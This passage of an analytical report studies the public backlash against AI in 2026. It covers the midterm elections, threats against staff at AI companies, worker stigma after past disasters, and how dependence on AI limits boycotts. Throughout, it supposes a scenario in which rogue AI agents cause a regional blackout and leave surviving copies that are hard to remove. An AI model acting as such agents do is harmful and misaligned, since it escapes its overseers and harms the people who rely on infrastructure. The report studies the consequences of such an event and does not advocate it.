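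In South Carolina, if the same people had voted in 2024 and 2026, at least 9% of them would have had to switch parties to erase an 18-point lead. If 3% of them had considered data centers the most important issue, as in NBC's national poll, and all of those voters had switched, the lead would have shrunk by 6 points, a third of what Andrews needed. This isn't a strict upper limit, because people can also switch over their second or third most important issue. But it suggests that AI could decide a close race and not a landslide.

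Disapproval of Trump explains much more of the result. About six in ten House voters disapproved of his performance, according to The Pulse of NH's *ABC News Voter Polls explain how Democrats won the US House*, and the 53% who strongly disapproved favoured Democrats by 89 points. Three quarters rated the economy negatively. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, reports that Democrats also had an edge on nearly every issue, with immigration the exception. One issue is unlikely to have caused a lead on almost all the others.

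Some evidence suggests that data centers had a separate effect on voting. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 adults that August. Among opponents of local data centers, 48% planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Much of that 23-point gap could arise because more Democrats (76%) than independents (67%) or Republicans (52%) opposed data centers. If the three groups were equally large, partisans voted for their own party, and independents favored Democrats 56 to 39, as in ABC's poll, opponents would favor Democrats by about 18 points even if the issue had no effect. The researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics and still found a link. But they couldn't tell from a single survey whether people chose Democrats because they opposed data centers or took their opinion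 of data centers from the party.

Other claims lack a comparison group. Newsweek rated members of Congress on their AI records and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated had favoured rapid AI adoption. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how many of the Republicans who survived in similar districts had done the same. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who supported a federal moratorium, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. They write for an outlet that campaigns on the issue, and a fair test would also count the supporters who lost.

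An analysis on social media cited by Reason found that Democrats who emphasized data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans in those races had also turned against data centers, so voters couldn't use the issue to tell the candidates apart. Democrats may also have run such advertisements more in districts that were hard to win. The message may also have been weaker than its supporters believed. Campaign staff in both parties told the New York Post before the election that it was performing poorly.

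Republicans probably lost some votes, and perhaps a few close races, because of AI. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) suggests that New Jersey's 2nd congressional district was one of those races. There is little sign yet of a realignment, a lasting change in which groups of voters support which party. Democrats improved among many groups at once in ABC's poll, which looks more like an ordinary swing against an unpopular president than a realignment.

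### Power bills and rogue AI

Most candidates who campaigned on AI attacked data centers, tax breaks and electricity prices rather than the risk of losing control of the technology. In the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned harm to the environment when explaining their view of data centers, 15% mentioned quality of life and 10% mentioned utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry, and some of them may have been thinking of jobs or privacy. Reason argues that anger about data centers was partly anger about prices, which would make it hard to separate from the issue most voters named first.

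CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a data center in their community, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. Data centers may therefore give people a way to vote on AI in general. But a candidate who wins by campaigning on electricity bills has no obvious mandate to regulate the training of new models, and lower bills could satisfy many of her supporters.

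More people in AP-NORC's September poll trusted neither party on AI than trusted either one. Democrats have a clearer advantage on data centers. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a 21-point lead on the issue among voters in battleground races, though the poll was for Climate Power, which campaigned on it. Similarly, Newsweek's ratings of Democrats and Republicans in Congress were close on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and far apart only on data centers.

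### A bloc, a split or a new party

After scenario A, members of both parties could work together more easily on safety than on data centers, because their records on safety are already similar. A Republican who supported emergency shutdown powers would not have to contradict years of votes. Most Republican voters also oppose data centers near their homes, but CBS found that they still voted mainly for Republicans. Republican politicians have some freedom to join a bipartisan safety bloc, but less electoral pressure to do so than the polls on AI suggest.

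The president could break up the bloc. If Trump went on dismissing warnings about AI after the blackout, he would be choosing Meguid's third response, opposition. Her theory is about new parties, but its logic should also apply to two large ones. AI safety would then become the Democrats' issue, as data centers now seem to be, and Republican legislators would have to choose between their president and frightened constituents. If he demanded strict controls himself, AI might stop dividing the parties within weeks. Most probably, the parties would cooperate in Congress on a few measures, then fight at the next election over who had failed to prevent the attack.

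Agreement between the parties could also make AI less important in elections. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, expects both parties' politicians to take a critical view of technology companies by 2028. If every candidate promises to control AI, voters who care about it will have to choose between them on other issues, as many did in Japan. The promises could then be vague, and few politicians would lose office for breaking them.

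A new American party is much less likely. It would have to win pluralities in individual states or districts, and its natural candidates can run in Democratic or Republican primaries instead. Bores's defeat doesn't show that such candidates can't win primaries, since the winner agreed with him on much of AI policy.

Outside the United States, most parties focused on AI want more of it. Team Mirai, which the AI engineer Takahiro Anno founded in Japan in 2025 to modernise politics with technology, won 11 seats in the lower house in February 2026. Denmark's Synthetic Party, an art project from 2022 with a chatbot as its leader, never qualified for a national ballot. In Britain's 2024 election, a businessman ran as "AI Steve", promised to let an AI system gather voters' views, and received 179 votes. No party founded to restrain AI seems to have won a seat in a national parliament.

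A new anti-AI party would have its best chance in a country like the Netherlands, where a party needs only a small share of the vote to win seats, and after a disaster that the large parties had played down. It would still need candidates and members in many towns. The German Greens gained theirs through years of campaigning against nuclear reactors, while Kada had less than three weeks to find them. Existing green, left-wing or nationalist parties already have both, and any of them could adopt the demand to restrain AI within days of a blackout. The new party would then have to explain why voters still needed it.

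## Hostility toward AI companies and their workers

On the day of an AI-caused disaster, anyone can shout at an engineer wearing a company jacket, while voters have to wait for an election to punish a politician. The engineer probably had nothing to do with the failure and might even be one of the few people who know how to stop it.

### From boycotts to violence

Hostility toward a company and its staff takes several forms, and those that demand more of participants are mostly rarer. Customers boycott a company by buying from someone else. People stigmatise its workers by shunning them or looking down on them because of where they work. Harassment is targeted abuse, a threat is a statement of intent to do harm, and violence is the act of doing harm.

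| Form | Usual cause | A measured example |
|---|---|---|
| Boycott | Anger at a brand with easy substitutes | BP stations sold about 4% less fuel in the month after the 2010 oil spill |
| Stigma | Working for a disgraced employer | 14% of workers at Fukushima Daiichi reported discrimination or slurs |
| Harassment | A visible person whom strangers can easily contact | 38% of 510 COVID-19 researchers reported some kind of attack, from insults to death threats |
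| Threats | Rage, a personal grievance or a wish to silence someone | 15% of 321 scientists who spoke publicly about COVID-19 had received death threats |
| Violence | A few people, often with other reasons too | 6 of those 321 scientists reported a physical attack |

These percentages come from very different groups. The 321 scientists Bianca Nogrady surveyed for *Nature* in 2021 had spoken to the media about the pandemic, so they were unusually exposed. Cathleen O'Grady reported in *Science* in 2022 on a survey sent to 9,585 researchers who had published on COVID-19, whether or not they were well known. Only 510 replied, and people with a bad experience had more reason to answer. If none of the others had been abused, the true share would be about 2%, not 38%.

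### How blame reaches employees

After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, the psychologists Brian Lickel, Toni Schmader and David Hamilton (2003) asked people who was to blame besides the two killers. Respondents blamed the killers' parents and friends more when they saw them and the killers as a close-knit group, reasoning that members of such a group had either encouraged the shooting or failed to prevent it. People could make either accusation against anyone at an AI company, since even an employee who did not build the failed system could have objected to it. Public resignations like Jacob Coxon's make other employees' silence look worse because they show that employees can speak out.

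People also punish those who are easy to target, even if they weren't responsible. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil from BP's well poured into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. Protesters picketed petrol stations with BP signs, although nearly all of them belonged to independent businesses that had no say in how BP drilled. Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2020) found that in the month after the spill, these stations' sales fell by 4.2% and their margins by 2.9 cents a gallon.

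A company's leaders can escape blame for the same reason. Four days after the gas leak at Bhopal, Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, flew to the city, where police arrested him. They released him on bail within hours and put him on a government plane to Delhi. He went home to the United States and never returned to stand trial. The seven people an Indian court convicted in 2010 all lived in India.

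Some campaigners also target the firms that do business with a company they oppose. From 1999, activists trying to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company that tested products on animals, targeted its suppliers, bank and insurer, including their employees. So many firms stopped working with Huntingdon that the British government had to arrange its banking and insurance. A similar campaign against an AI company would have many more targets, such as chip makers, power companies, data-center owners and thousands of business customers.

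### The workers at Fukushima

The best measurements of stigma after a technology disaster come from Fukushima. In May and June 2011, two to three months after the accident, the psychiatrist Jun Shigemura and colleagues surveyed full-time Tepco employees at the Daiichi plant and at Daini, a plant 12 kilometres south that the tsunami damaged without causing a meltdown. They published their findings in a letter in the medical journal *JAMA* the following year, according to Medical Xpress' *Studies examine health consequences of meltdown, damage to Fukushima nuclear power plants* (2012).

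Discrimination or slurs affected 14% of the Daiichi workers and 11% of the Daini workers, according to EHS Today's *Fukushima Workers Experienced Psychological Distress Following Meltdown*. The small gap suggests that people blamed workers more for being employed by Tepco than for what had happened at their own plant. KRWG, an American public radio station, reported that Tepco's blue uniform had earned workers respect before the accident but now marked them out. Workers told therapists that displaced residents had harangued them, according to Time's *Why Fukushima Workers Are Facing Threats and Stigma* (2012). Many of the workers were themselves displaced.

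Almost half of the Fukushima Daiichi workers reported psychological distress, and just under a third had symptoms of post-traumatic stress, according to HR Reporter's *High distress seen in Japanese nuclear plant workers*. If the survey is accurate, abuse can't have been the main cause of the distress. Even if every Daiichi worker who met abuse was distressed, they would make up less than a third of the distressed workers, and explosions, dead colleagues and lost homes affected many more people. A press report in the Japan Disasters Digital Archive, *TEPCO workers in Fukushima distressed by abuse after nuclear disaster*, nevertheless attributes the distress mainly to personal attacks. Shigemura's team did find that abuse was more closely linked to poor mental health than anything else it asked about, but that only means abused workers were much more likely than their colleagues to be unwell.

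A year later, 968 of the workers filled in a second questionnaire. *The longitudinal mental health impact of Fukushima nuclear disaster exposures* (Tanisho, Shigemura and colleagues, 2016) found that distress had fallen overall, but that workers who had experienced slurs early on still tended to be more distressed than colleagues who had started out equally distressed. The effect was small. A difference of one standard deviation in exposure to slurs went with a difference of 0.065 standard deviations in general distress and 0.079 in post-traumatic stress (the standardised coefficients). If about 13% of these workers had experienced slurs, their later general distress would be about a fifth of a standard deviation higher than that of otherwise similar colleagues, and the gap in post-traumatic stress would be slightly larger. These figures exclude any harm the abuse had done before the first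 survey.

The study can't establish that the slurs caused the lasting distress, because workers who were already struggling may have noticed or remembered more abuse. Of the 1,355 workers with usable answers in 2011, 387 were missing from the follow-up because they had quit, moved or not completed the forms. Tanisho and colleagues surveyed only Tepco's own employees, although several other companies supplied workers to the plants.

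*Mental Health Consequences of the Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima*, a review of research on the three accidents, found discrimination listed as a risk factor only in the Fukushima studies. Researchers at the other two sites may not have asked about it, so nobody knows whether workers there fared better. The review also suggests that the stigma around radiation in Japan may stem partly from the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. After an AI disaster, nobody would think an AI engineer was contaminated, but people could still direct their anger at the employer toward its workers.

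### Threats against AI staff in 2026

The most serious case so far happened before any AI disaster. Prosecutors allege that on April 10, 2026, a 20-year-old Texas man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. The fire damaged a gate, and nobody was hurt. Police said he was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors (Gold, 2026, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home held without bail*).

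California charged the man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home with two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, as well as attempted arson and attempted criminal threats. In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. The state charges carry penalties from 19 years to life, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He faces two federal charges, one over an unregistered firearm and one over using explosives to damage property. A federal prosecutor promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism, but neither federal charge is a terrorism offence.

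On July 8 a judge set an August 19 preliminary hearing, which tests whether the evidence justifies a trial, for the man accused of attacking the OpenAI CEO's home. The defence says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He has a diagnosis that could make him eligible for treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyers were not seeking that in July. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported in June that police were also looking for a young woman they thought might be a co-conspirator. She had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, which alone is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

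In July, The Wall Street Journal described police records of several other incidents involving staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| 2026 | Reported incident | Apparent motive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 10 | Firebombing of Altman's home | Fear of extinction; the defence cites psychosis | Not-guilty plea, no trial by July |
| April 15 | Man enters Anthropic's lobby and says an executive will be killed | Unclear; he said he wanted to warn someone | No arrest |
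| April | Job applicant threatens the children of Anthropic staff online | Belief that the company stole his work | No arrest; he denied wanting to hurt anyone |
| June | Customer threatens to bring a gun to Anthropic | A refund, and no human to talk to | Company reported him to police |

Fear of extinction was the apparent motive in only one of these four cases. The customer who wanted his money back could have been angry with any company, although he also complained that he couldn't talk to a human at Anthropic. None of the four clearly involved someone who had lost a job to AI, but job loss may explain some of the milder hostility. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, told a conference that people who hear their job will disappear "go for the pitchfork". Passers-by who shout at a San Francisco café run by Corgi, an AI insurance company, sometimes complain about rents and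 water.

Liferaft, a company that scans the internet for threats, told the Journal that online threats against AI chiefs and data centers grew sevenfold between late February and May, then declined somewhat in June. Liferaft sells this monitoring to large companies, so it gains customers when they are worried. A sevenfold rise could mean an increase from 10 threats to 70 or from 1,000 to 7,000. A rise is believable, since the police records come from the same months.

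Groups that warn about AI condemned the attack on Altman's home. The Future of Life Institute's president said violence had no place in the debate. PauseAI said the suspect had no role in the organisation but had posted about 34 messages on its Discord forum over two years, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). None of the messages explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as ambiguous.

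Believing that AI is likely to cause human extinction is a very weak predictor of who will become violent. In the 2026 poll, 27% of American voters, or more than 40 million people, held this belief, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. Some people will argue that predictions of extinction lead to attacks, because someone who thinks everyone is about to die might feel that violence is justified, and the suspect's reported writings fit that concern. The belief may affect whom a violent person targets.

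### Whether threats would rise with public anger

Online threats multiplied in the spring of 2026, although Quinnipiac's polls in March and September found opinion on AI almost unchanged. News of the attack on Altman's home may have encouraged others to make threats, or the people monitoring threats may have searched harder after it. Either way, average opinion would not have predicted the rise.

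Violence can also occur long after the public has calmed down. Prima Linea, a far-left terrorist group, murdered the Seveso plant's production director nearly four years after the accident. The group was already shooting managers and officials elsewhere in Italy. The disaster made him a target, but the group had taken up violence for other reasons.

Attackers are so few that even a large rise in the danger may be hard to see. Suppose a country can expect one attack on AI staff in an average year, and a disaster raises that to three. If attackers act independently, the chance of at least one attack in a year rises from 63% to 95%, and the chance of three or more rises from 8% to 58%. Copycats would make attacks more likely to cluster. But even a country with tens of millions of furious people would probably see only a handful of attacks, so a month without one would not prove that the danger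 had passed.

Boycotts and stigma should follow public anger more closely, since they need many people. After scenario A, many employees would probably be insulted or shunned, while most threats would go to a few famous executives and spokespeople. Scenario A would leave thousands of bereaved relatives, whose grievance would be far more serious than wanting a refund. Most of them would sue or campaign. Virologists received threats during COVID-19, and in scenario B they would probably receive more than AI engineers would.

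The people repairing the damage could become targets too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health officials received threats over the restrictions they imposed. If regulators shut down cloud services to remove the last rogue agents, they could face similar threats from people who lost work or income.

### What hostility does to the response

The clearest evidence that harassment drives out people a country needs in an emergency comes from American public health. Julie Ward and colleagues (2022) found that 57% of the local health departments they surveyed had experienced harassment during roughly the first ten months of the pandemic. They also counted 222 officials nationwide who left their posts, 36% of them amid reports of harassment. Some would have left anyway because of exhaustion or political disputes. Resignations at Tepco also rose after the Fukushima accident, but the company had cut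 pay, so the effect of stigma is unclear.

Harassment also makes experts quieter. In the *Nature* survey, the scientists who were abused most often were the most likely to say it had made them less willing to speak to the media. Something similar may already be happening in AI. The Wall Street Journal reports that some technology leaders stay quiet about AI to avoid attention, and that others who once warned about job losses now emphasise the benefits. Fear of attack is only one possible reason, since warnings about job losses are also bad for business. But if threats discourage executives from talking about AI's dangers, the public will learn less about them.

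Public hostility could encourage or discourage whistleblowing. Engineers who feel ashamed of their employer may talk to reporters or investigators, while those who feel attacked may defend their company and keep quiet. Fear of prosecution would encourage silence even among people who had done nothing violent or dishonest. The effect on recruitment is equally hard to predict. The number of Americans taking degrees in nuclear engineering fell steeply in the two decades after Three Mile Island, but utilities had also stopped ordering reactors. AI companies pay far better than utilities and might still fill their posts, but they could lose the applicants who care most about what the public thinks of them. Those applicants may also be the most likely to object to a reckless decision.

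Losing specialists would matter most in the first days after a disaster. Two weeks after the leak at Bhopal, the Indian authorities relied on the plant's own workers to get rid of the remaining toxic chemical by turning it into pesticide. Ashok Kalelkar, a consultant whose firm worked for Union Carbide, wrote in 1988 that Indian officials had long prevented the company's investigators from interviewing those workers. The officials had reason to distrust a company that was about to defend itself in court, but the delay made it harder to settle the already disputed cause of the leak.

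In scenario A, the engineers who trained the agents might know best how to recognise surviving copies. If threats drove them into hiding, or if police arrested them before anyone asked for their help, the blackout could last longer. There is no documented case of this at an AI company. At Fukushima, workers who had faced abuse stayed at both plants, so hostility does not necessarily stop people from doing emergency work.

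### What has reduced threats and stigma

Threats against animal researchers in Britain fell steeply after the mid-2000s. Police had set up a specialist unit, courts had kept protesters away from staff, and a 2005 law had made it a crime to harm a research company by intimidating its suppliers. In 2009 a court jailed leaders of the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences for conspiracy to blackmail. These measures overlapped, so nobody can say which helped most, but together they seem to have worked against a small, organised group. They would probably do less against people who act alone. A judge has ordered the suspect in the attack on Sam Altman to stay away from Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives if released, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*.

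Activists sometimes notice a dangerous person before the police do. In November 2025, StopAI said one of its co-founders had assaulted a colleague and renounced nonviolence, and that it had warned the police and AI companies. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors. The co-founder did not carry out an attack, though nobody knows whether he would have without the warning.

Companies have relied mainly on guards and a low profile to protect their staff. In 2025, 38.1% of technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reported spending on executive protection, up from 26.8% in 2021. The killing of health-insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024 probably explains part of the increase. Bodyguards do little for junior staff, so AI companies increasingly advise them not to wear company logos. This would have helped at Fukushima, where uniforms identified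 workers, but it doesn't protect employees whose names are already online from being identified that way.

There is less evidence on how to reduce stigma. Tanisho and colleagues recommend early mental-health checks and efforts to reduce public criticism of workers, but they did not test either. BP gave its station owners money and cut their card fees, which eased their losses but may not have improved public opinion of them. Officials could also explain early who made the decisions that led to a disaster, so that people could blame those decision-makers instead of whichever employees they encounter. That would be hard if the company kept the evidence secret.

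One way to get that evidence is a confidential reporting system like the one NASA has run for air safety since 1976. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes can usually avoid a penalty, and the system has collected more than a million reports. It excludes crimes and accidents, so an AI version could not offer immunity after scenario A, but it could collect reports of smaller failures beforehand.

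Anthropic says that it tracks people whose behaviour worries its security staff, and that it was already watching several of those involved in incidents it reported to police. Such tracking may catch a dangerous person early. But *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported in September that the company was also building a system to monitor activism against AI. If Anthropic watched peaceful campaigners the same way as people who make threats, it could lose the cooperation of groups like StopAI, which had warned companies about one of its own founders.

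## How dependence on AI limits a backlash

Most people who dislike AI companies will never threaten anyone who works for one, and many will keep using the companies' products. People who oppose a technology stop using it only when they can tolerate doing without it. European shoppers who objected to GM soy could buy a different product, but an office worker who objects to AI may have to stay late to finish the same work without it.

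### What refusing costs

How hard it is to give up an AI tool depends first on whether something else can do the same job, and then on how long it takes to switch. Who bears the burden matters too. A city council loses little by banning a tool if only its clerks have to do the extra work. People also have to decide whether their own refusal would change anything.

Suppose AI saves an employee three hours a week, and she values each hour at $30. Refusing to use it would cost her about $4,700 a year. If her refusal had a one-in-a-million chance of changing a company's policy, she would have to value that change at $4.7 billion for the chance alone to justify the sacrifice. She might still refuse on principle, but that is easier when the sacrifice is smaller. Voting against a data center would take her perhaps an hour, and she could keep using AI, so dependence should reduce boycotts much more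 than hostile votes.

### Reactors, Facebook and the 737 MAX

Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's 54 reactors supplied roughly a quarter of its electricity. By May 2012 all were idle. The country managed because it had gas, coal and oil plants and people saved power, but household electricity prices rose by about a quarter between 2010 and 2014. Japan still spent 10.7 trillion yen ($68 billion), or about $550 per person, on imported gas and coal in 2024, according to Dawn's *Japan prepares to restart world’s biggest nuclear plant, 15 years after Fukushima*, though it would have imported much of this fuel anyway.

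Opinion changed when fuel became more expensive. In February 2022, 38% of respondents to an Asahi Shimbun poll supported restarting reactors and 47% opposed it. A year later, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up gas prices, 51% were in favour and 42% against. Fading memories of the accident may explain some of the long-term change, but they are unlikely to explain a 13-point rise in one year.

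In January 2026, Tepco restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the first it had run since the Fukushima accident. It was the fifteenth reactor to restart in Japan, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026). Tepco's customers were paying at least 10% more than customers of two utilities with more reactors running, and another utility planned to cut household bills by 11% if its reactor restarted (The Japan News, *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy*, 2026).

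People near the plant had more reason to object, since they face the risk while the electricity goes to Tokyo. In a survey published in October 2025, 60% of Niigata prefecture's residents said the conditions for a restart had not been met. The prefecture's assembly backed the restart anyway. Tepco had promised Niigata 100 billion yen over ten years, or about $30 a year per resident, and the national government agreed to pay for evacuation routes, as *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2025* (2025) describes. Dependence has not been enough to restart every reactor, however. In September 2026 another utility withdrew its application to restart two reactors at Hamaoka after a scandal over falsified earthquake data.

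People who leave Facebook lose contact with friends. In March 2018, newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their permission. In a Pew survey that May and June, 26% of American users said they had deleted the app from their phone within the past year, and 42% had taken a break of several weeks or more. Yet Facebook had 185 million daily users in the United States and Canada in the first quarter of 2018 and 186 million in the last. Most of those who left must have come back, or others replaced them. When Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) asked American users how much they would want to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks, the median answer was about $100. Public anger had more effect through regulators, who fined the company $5 billion in 2019.

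Passengers didn't have to refuse to fly on the Boeing 737 MAX, because regulators grounded all 387 of them in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. Airlines had other planes, so the grounding barely affected travellers. In December 2020, when the MAX was about to return to American service, 57% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they would be unlikely to fly on one after hearing about its safety problems. But avoiding it meant checking the aircraft type, perhaps paying more, and hoping that the airline didn't swap planes. United Airlines ordered 200 more six months later, so it evidently didn't expect many passengers to avoid the plane. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the travel site Kayak reported a 15-fold rise in the use of its filter for excluding the model. Nobody seems to have published how many people changed flights.

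The Boeing 737 MAX case suggests that a government could withdraw one AI model fairly easily if its customers could switch to another. Dependence on AI would then protect the industry as a whole, but not the company that caused the disaster.

### France and the direction of cause

France gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors. This dependence may have led the French to accept nuclear power, but the state was able to build that many reactors only because opponents failed to stop it in the 1970s. Acceptance, or at least weak resistance, may therefore also have produced the dependence, and each could then have reinforced the other.

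*Structural Dependence and Attitudinal Divergence* (Song, Kim and Koo, 2026) compared EU countries using a 2009 survey of 26,663 people. In countries with nuclear plants, 31% wanted to reduce nuclear power's share of energy, compared with 41% in countries without them, but the share who wanted more was 18.5% in both groups. Song and colleagues call this "reluctant acceptance". France fits this pattern poorly, because 39% of its people wanted less nuclear power and only 13% wanted more. The study compares countries at a single point in time, so it can't establish whether the dependence or the acceptance came first.

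Dependence on a technology doesn't reliably stop public opinion from shifting after an accident. Song and colleagues cite research by Prati and Zani (2013), who found that opinion shifted less after Fukushima in countries more dependent on nuclear power. But in GlobeScan's polls, opposition to new reactors rose as much in France as in Germany. The French government had more to lose than the German government by acting on that opposition.

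### Who uses AI, and who needs it

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Earlier that year, it reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and over 50 million subscribers, so only about one user in eighteen was paying. Many of the others may also depend on ChatGPT, but OpenAI has never had to find out how much they would pay for it.

In July 2026, 22% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, up from between 17% and 20% in the six months to early May (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Older figures are lower partly because the question used to cover only the production of goods and services (Federal Reserve, 2026). Large firms use AI more, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that the 18% of firms using it around the start of the year employed 32% of workers. Individuals report more use than firms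 do, with about 41% using generative AI for work in November 2025 (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026). This suggests that many employees use it whether or not their employer has adopted it.

AI is also common in places where a failure could be dangerous. In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI linked to their patient records, according to federal health data. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, found that eleven agencies listed 1,110 uses of AI that year, about twice as many as in 2023. These figures are counts of organisations and projects, so a hospital that rarely uses its only AI tool counts the same as one that couldn't manage its wards without AI.

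The best way to find out whether people need AI or use it out of habit is to take it away. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, to work without AI chatbots for four days. They put tasks off, accepted lower standards and sometimes worked overtime. Several also felt that the work was more their own. All ten got through the four days, but one said she would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due.

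Software developers seem more attached to AI, and their attachment has probably grown. *AI and jobs* (2025) cites a study of 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, which found no overall change in experienced developers' productivity when Italy blocked ChatGPT in April 2023. The chatbot was only five months old, and *Beyond Code* (2025) points out that the study covered a short period. By early 2026, METR (2026) was struggling to recruit developers for an experiment that required them to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which must have put some people off.

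Even so, AI-assisted tasks in METR's experiment took only 18% less time among returning developers and 4% less among new ones, and both results are consistent with no saving. METR thinks the true benefit is larger because the developers keenest to use AI did not take part. But people can hate to give up a tool that saves them less time than they believe, and a politician who threatened to remove it would anger them however much time it saved.

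### What boycotts achieved in 2026

The largest AI boycott of 2026 was more about politics than safety. QuitGPT began in late January, after OpenAI's president and his wife each gave $12.5 million to a committee supporting Donald Trump. By mid-February, 17,000 people had signed up, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*. OpenAI later agreed to supply the Pentagon after its rival Anthropic refused the government's terms.

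Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in one day. Daily users fell by 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but were only 2% below the previous week, so much of the fall may have been the usual weekend dip. Website visits fell more, by 17% from the week before.

QuitGPT claimed more than 2.5 million participants by early March. That figure includes people who cancelled, promised to stop or shared news of the boycott, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). Even if all of them had quit, they would have been about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

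The effect on uninstalls lasted longer than a weekend. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) reports that uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year before, and 132% higher in April. But ChatGPT had grown from about 500 million weekly users to over 900 million over that year. If uninstalls normally rise in proportion to users, growth alone would have raised them by about 80%, which leaves April's uninstalls only about 30% above normal.

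Many boycotters switched to another chatbot. Anthropic's Claude overtook ChatGPT in daily American downloads on March 2. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) describes consumers increasingly choosing Google's Gemini that June, though ChatGPT still had over a billion monthly users. A price increase would probably have a similar effect. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 20% of 69 paying ChatGPT users said they would switch to a competitor if the price rose by a quarter, and 14.5% (ten people) said they would stop using AI altogether.

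There is little reliable evidence that people are giving up AI as a whole. *Rise of the AI refuseniks* (Nield, 2026) covers a survey by its website's own publisher under two different headlines. According to one, 31% of people are ditching AI for human contact; according to the other, heavy daily use fell by 31%, which could mean a fall from 10% of people to 7%. Avoiding AI completely is also barely possible. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026), an article from a marketing firm, notes that people can delete a chatbot but still encounter AI in search engines, banking, maps and their phones.

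### What scenario A could stop

Dependence protects the AI that people already use. Hundreds of millions would notice within a day if their chatbot disappeared, but nobody yet relies on a model still in training or an unbuilt data center. Builders, landowners and local treasurers may defend a planned data center, but its future users live all over the world and don't know which building will serve them. Voters can therefore reject a planned data center without giving up anything they already have, as Americans did in November 2026.

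The table shows estimates of how quickly governments could halt different uses of AI after scenario A without causing hardship that would turn the public against the halt.

| What would stop | What could replace it | Who would object | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents behind the blackout | Rival agents or staff | Their business customers | A week |
| Larger training runs | Existing models | Developers and investors | A week |
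| New data centers | Existing ones | Builders, landowners, some local officials | Weeks to a year |
| One company's chatbot | Other chatbots | Its users, until they switch | A week |
| All autonomous coding agents | Developers, with more delay | Software companies and their customers | About a year |
| AI in hospitals and bank fraud checks | Older software and more staff | Patients, doctors, banks | A year or more, one use at a time |
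| Models already on private computers | Nothing needed, since they would keep running | Their owners | Not at all |

Officials could also switch off every chatbot within a week, but the ban probably wouldn't last. Users would complain immediately, and many could get around it by running models on their own computers. People in the blacked-out regions would already have spent a week without AI, but they probably wouldn't have learned much about whether they needed it, because they would also have had no heating, refrigerators or card payments.

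### How dependence can deepen anger

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a failing organisation, leaving it ("exit") and complaining ("voice"). People are more likely to complain when they can't leave, so a technology that people can't stop using could provoke more protest than one they can give up.

OpenAI's users protested in August 2025 when the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to the old model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest on X. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and more described it as a friend. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show how committed protesters argued but reveal little about ordinary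 users. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) also found emotional attachment in at least 30.5% of the Reddit complaints about GPT-5 it examined, although such attachment accounted for less than 2% of ChatGPT use.

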